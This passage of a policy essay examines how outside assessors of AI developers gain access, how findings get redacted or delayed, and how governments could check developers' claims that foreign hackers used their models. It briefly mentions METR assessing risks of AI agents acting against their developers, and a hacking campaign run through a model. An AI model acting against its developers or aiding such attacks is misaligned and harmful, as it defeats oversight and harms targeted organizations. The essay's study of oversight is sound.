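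OpenAI's terms restrict access more tightly. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access, and OpenAI had to approve the staff it sent. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who complained that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with something embarrassing to report would probably keep quiet. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

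Under a further condition quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from having office gossip published, but it also lets the company keep some true statements out of a report by declining to confirm them. Apollo is allowed to tell readers that OpenAI declined.

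The ban on publishing results about internal models may matter most to governments, because officials want to know about a model before its release. The public version of Transluce's report will cover only models that OpenAI has already released. The full version will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could in principle pass on a warning.

In some respects OpenAI's terms compare well with Anthropic's. OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. It has also spread the work over four organizations, so losing one would matter less. But the four are not equally independent. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire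 for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

Anthropic accepts that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. It gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators. One of the others is the consultancy Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it would benefit if Claude sold well.

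Anthropic's experience suggests that deeper access may come with heavier redaction. In the spring of 2026, METR assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. In November, when METR's staff had seen far more of Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence the staff found most informative. This is only one comparison, and the two reports covered different subjects, but it makes sense that evaluators who see more secrets can publish a smaller share of what they see.

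The right to disclose a redaction is therefore one of the most valuable terms in these agreements. It lets METR, Apollo and Transluce tell readers when missing evidence affected their conclusions. Readers of the November report know that the evidence exists and roughly what it concerns, while readers of a developer's own report may never learn that anything is missing.

Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms. Developers would grant any request for access unless they had a specific reason to refuse, which they would have to explain to the assessors. Assessors would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. Developers could redact only narrow categories of sensitive information. Unresolved dangers would go to the board and, if the board did not resolve them, to a government body. OpenAI's pilots fall well short of these terms because they are brief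 and cover only agreed topics.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is normal for software flaws that a hacker could exploit. It is harder to justify when assessors find that a developer has understated a risk, because the developer only has to correct its statement.

Even with good terms of access, assessors can lose their independence because they work beside the people they are judging and the developer can decline to invite them back. Access also doesn't guarantee good work. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes.

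### Remedies for claims about adversaries

Auditors and embedded assessors would mostly check what developers say about their own models. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes deliberate misuse among the risks an auditor should examine, so an auditor could verify how hackers had used a model. An assessor at Anthropic could count the accounts the company has closed for distillation. But neither the paper nor the agreements call for judgments about who ordered an attack, how much a Chinese laboratory gained from distillation or what Beijing intends.

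Four older practices could help with such questions. Each applies precedent to AI, although parts of two appear in proposals about developers' own models or about evaluators.

#### A duty to hand over the evidence

When a developer blames a foreign state for an attack, the government could require the developer to give a designated agency the records behind the claim. These would include the attackers' instructions to the model, the model's answers, and the internet addresses and payment details of the accounts they used. Intelligence analysts could then compare the records with evidence the developer has never seen, such as intercepted messages.

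Two laws are partial precedents. A law Congress passed in 2022 will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it defines these mainly by deaths, very large damage or loss of control over a model, so an ordinary spying campaign would not count. For risks from developers' own models, Brundage and colleagues want some regulators to receive full audit reports. Logan Graham of Anthropic asked Congress for more sharing of threat intelligence, but not for a legal duty to share it.

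The main drawback would be the loss of privacy, because a developer's records contain its customers' conversations and investigators may pick out the wrong accounts. Governments could also abuse the power, and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon shows why a company might fear that. If the duty applied only when a developer made a public accusation, the developer could avoid it by saying nothing. It would be better for the duty to apply as soon as a developer concluded that a state was probably responsible.

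#### Competing analyses with recorded dissent

Officials could give the same evidence to several groups and have each write its own assessment before seeing the others'. For example, an intelligence agency, CAISI and a university team with security clearances might each estimate how far China is behind and state which assumption most affected the estimate. A developer could also contribute an estimate, with its conflict of interest noted alongside.

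Recorded dissent would show officials where the groups disagreed and why, as it did during the missile gap, but it would not help if every group made the same mistake. Officials would also have to choose the groups more fairly than the organizers of Team B did. The extra analysts would cost money, and waiting for several reports could be dangerous during an attack.

#### A nonprofit adviser

The Pentagon could take its advice on foreign AI from a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), as the Air Force took advice on space systems from the Aerospace Corporation. It would not need to found a new one, because RAND and MITRE both run FFRDCs and already study AI.

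A nonprofit adviser has no models to sell, but it still needs evidence. MITRE's entry on the 2025 hacking campaign closely follows Anthropic's account, presumably because MITRE had little other evidence. Without a right to the underlying records, a nonprofit might only repeat a developer's claim under a more trusted name. The MIT ransomware paper showed how misleading that can be. The adviser would also depend on its government sponsor for work and compete with developers for staff.

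#### A ban on both advising and selling

The strictest remedy would make a company choose between advising the government about threats and selling it the response. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar ban that would stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They borrow the idea from a 2002 law that stops financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. Applying such a ban to AI developers would mean extending the 2009 restrictions on weapons contractors.

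Under a complete ban, the Pentagon would probably lose its early information about new models. Under a narrower ban, it would lose much less. It could keep the briefings in which companies explain what their own next models will do, and drop the clauses under which the companies comment on its strategy for adopting AI or describe adversaries' tactics. Other people can do that work, and some of them know more about foreign militaries than the companies do.

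Even the complete ban would not cover testimony, published reports or letters to the White House.

### One attack, eight remedies

Suppose a developer announces that hackers working for a foreign government have used its model to attack 30 organizations. It says AI did 85 per cent of the work and recommends that Congress restrict open models, which compete with the one it sells. This hypothetical attack resembles the one Anthropic reported in 2025. Congress would want to know whether the attack happened as described, who was behind it, and whether the restriction would make such attacks less common.

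| Remedy | Did it happen as described? | Who was behind it? | Would the policy help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No check | No check | Congress learns that the developer would gain |
| Recusal | No check | No check | The developer makes no recommendation |
| Outside auditor | Checks a sample of records | Little help | No check |
| Embedded assessor | Checks the full records, if the developer allows it | Little help | No check |
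| Duty to hand over evidence | An agency checks the records | An agency compares them with secret intelligence | No direct check |
| Competing analyses | Several groups check, if they have the records | Congress sees any disagreement | Several groups test the argument |
| Nonprofit adviser | Checks, if it has the records | Helps, if it has secret intelligence | Tests the argument |
| Ban on advising and selling | No check | No check | Stops only advice under contract |

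An auditor or embedded assessor could settle much of the first question. The figure of 85 per cent, for example, depends on what the developer counted as work. An assessor with the records could recalculate it by time spent, steps taken or steps that succeeded, and might get three quite different figures. But neither an auditor nor an embedded assessor could say much about who sent the hackers, because a spy can rent a server in any country and work at any hours.

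The duty to hand over evidence would help most with that second question, since intelligence agencies may already know who controls the servers. But an agency can have its own reasons to blame a particular country, so the duty would work better if a second group also examined the records and noted any disagreement.

Confirming every fact about the attack would still not justify restricting open models, because the hackers used the developer's own closed model and the restriction would not have stopped them. The developer could reasonably reply that the hackers would switch to an open model once it closed their accounts. Hunt.io's discovery of hackers using Claude Code and DeepSeek together gives that argument some support.

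A nonprofit adviser or a government testing body could test the argument by taking the steps of the attack from the developer's records, repeating them on a simulated network with the best open model, and counting how many succeeded. If the open model did nearly as well, the developer would have a case for worrying about open models, though Congress would still have to consider whether an American law could keep foreign hackers from downloading one. If the open model failed at most of the steps, better safeguards on the developer's own product would probably prevent more attacks than restricting open models would, at least until open models caught up.
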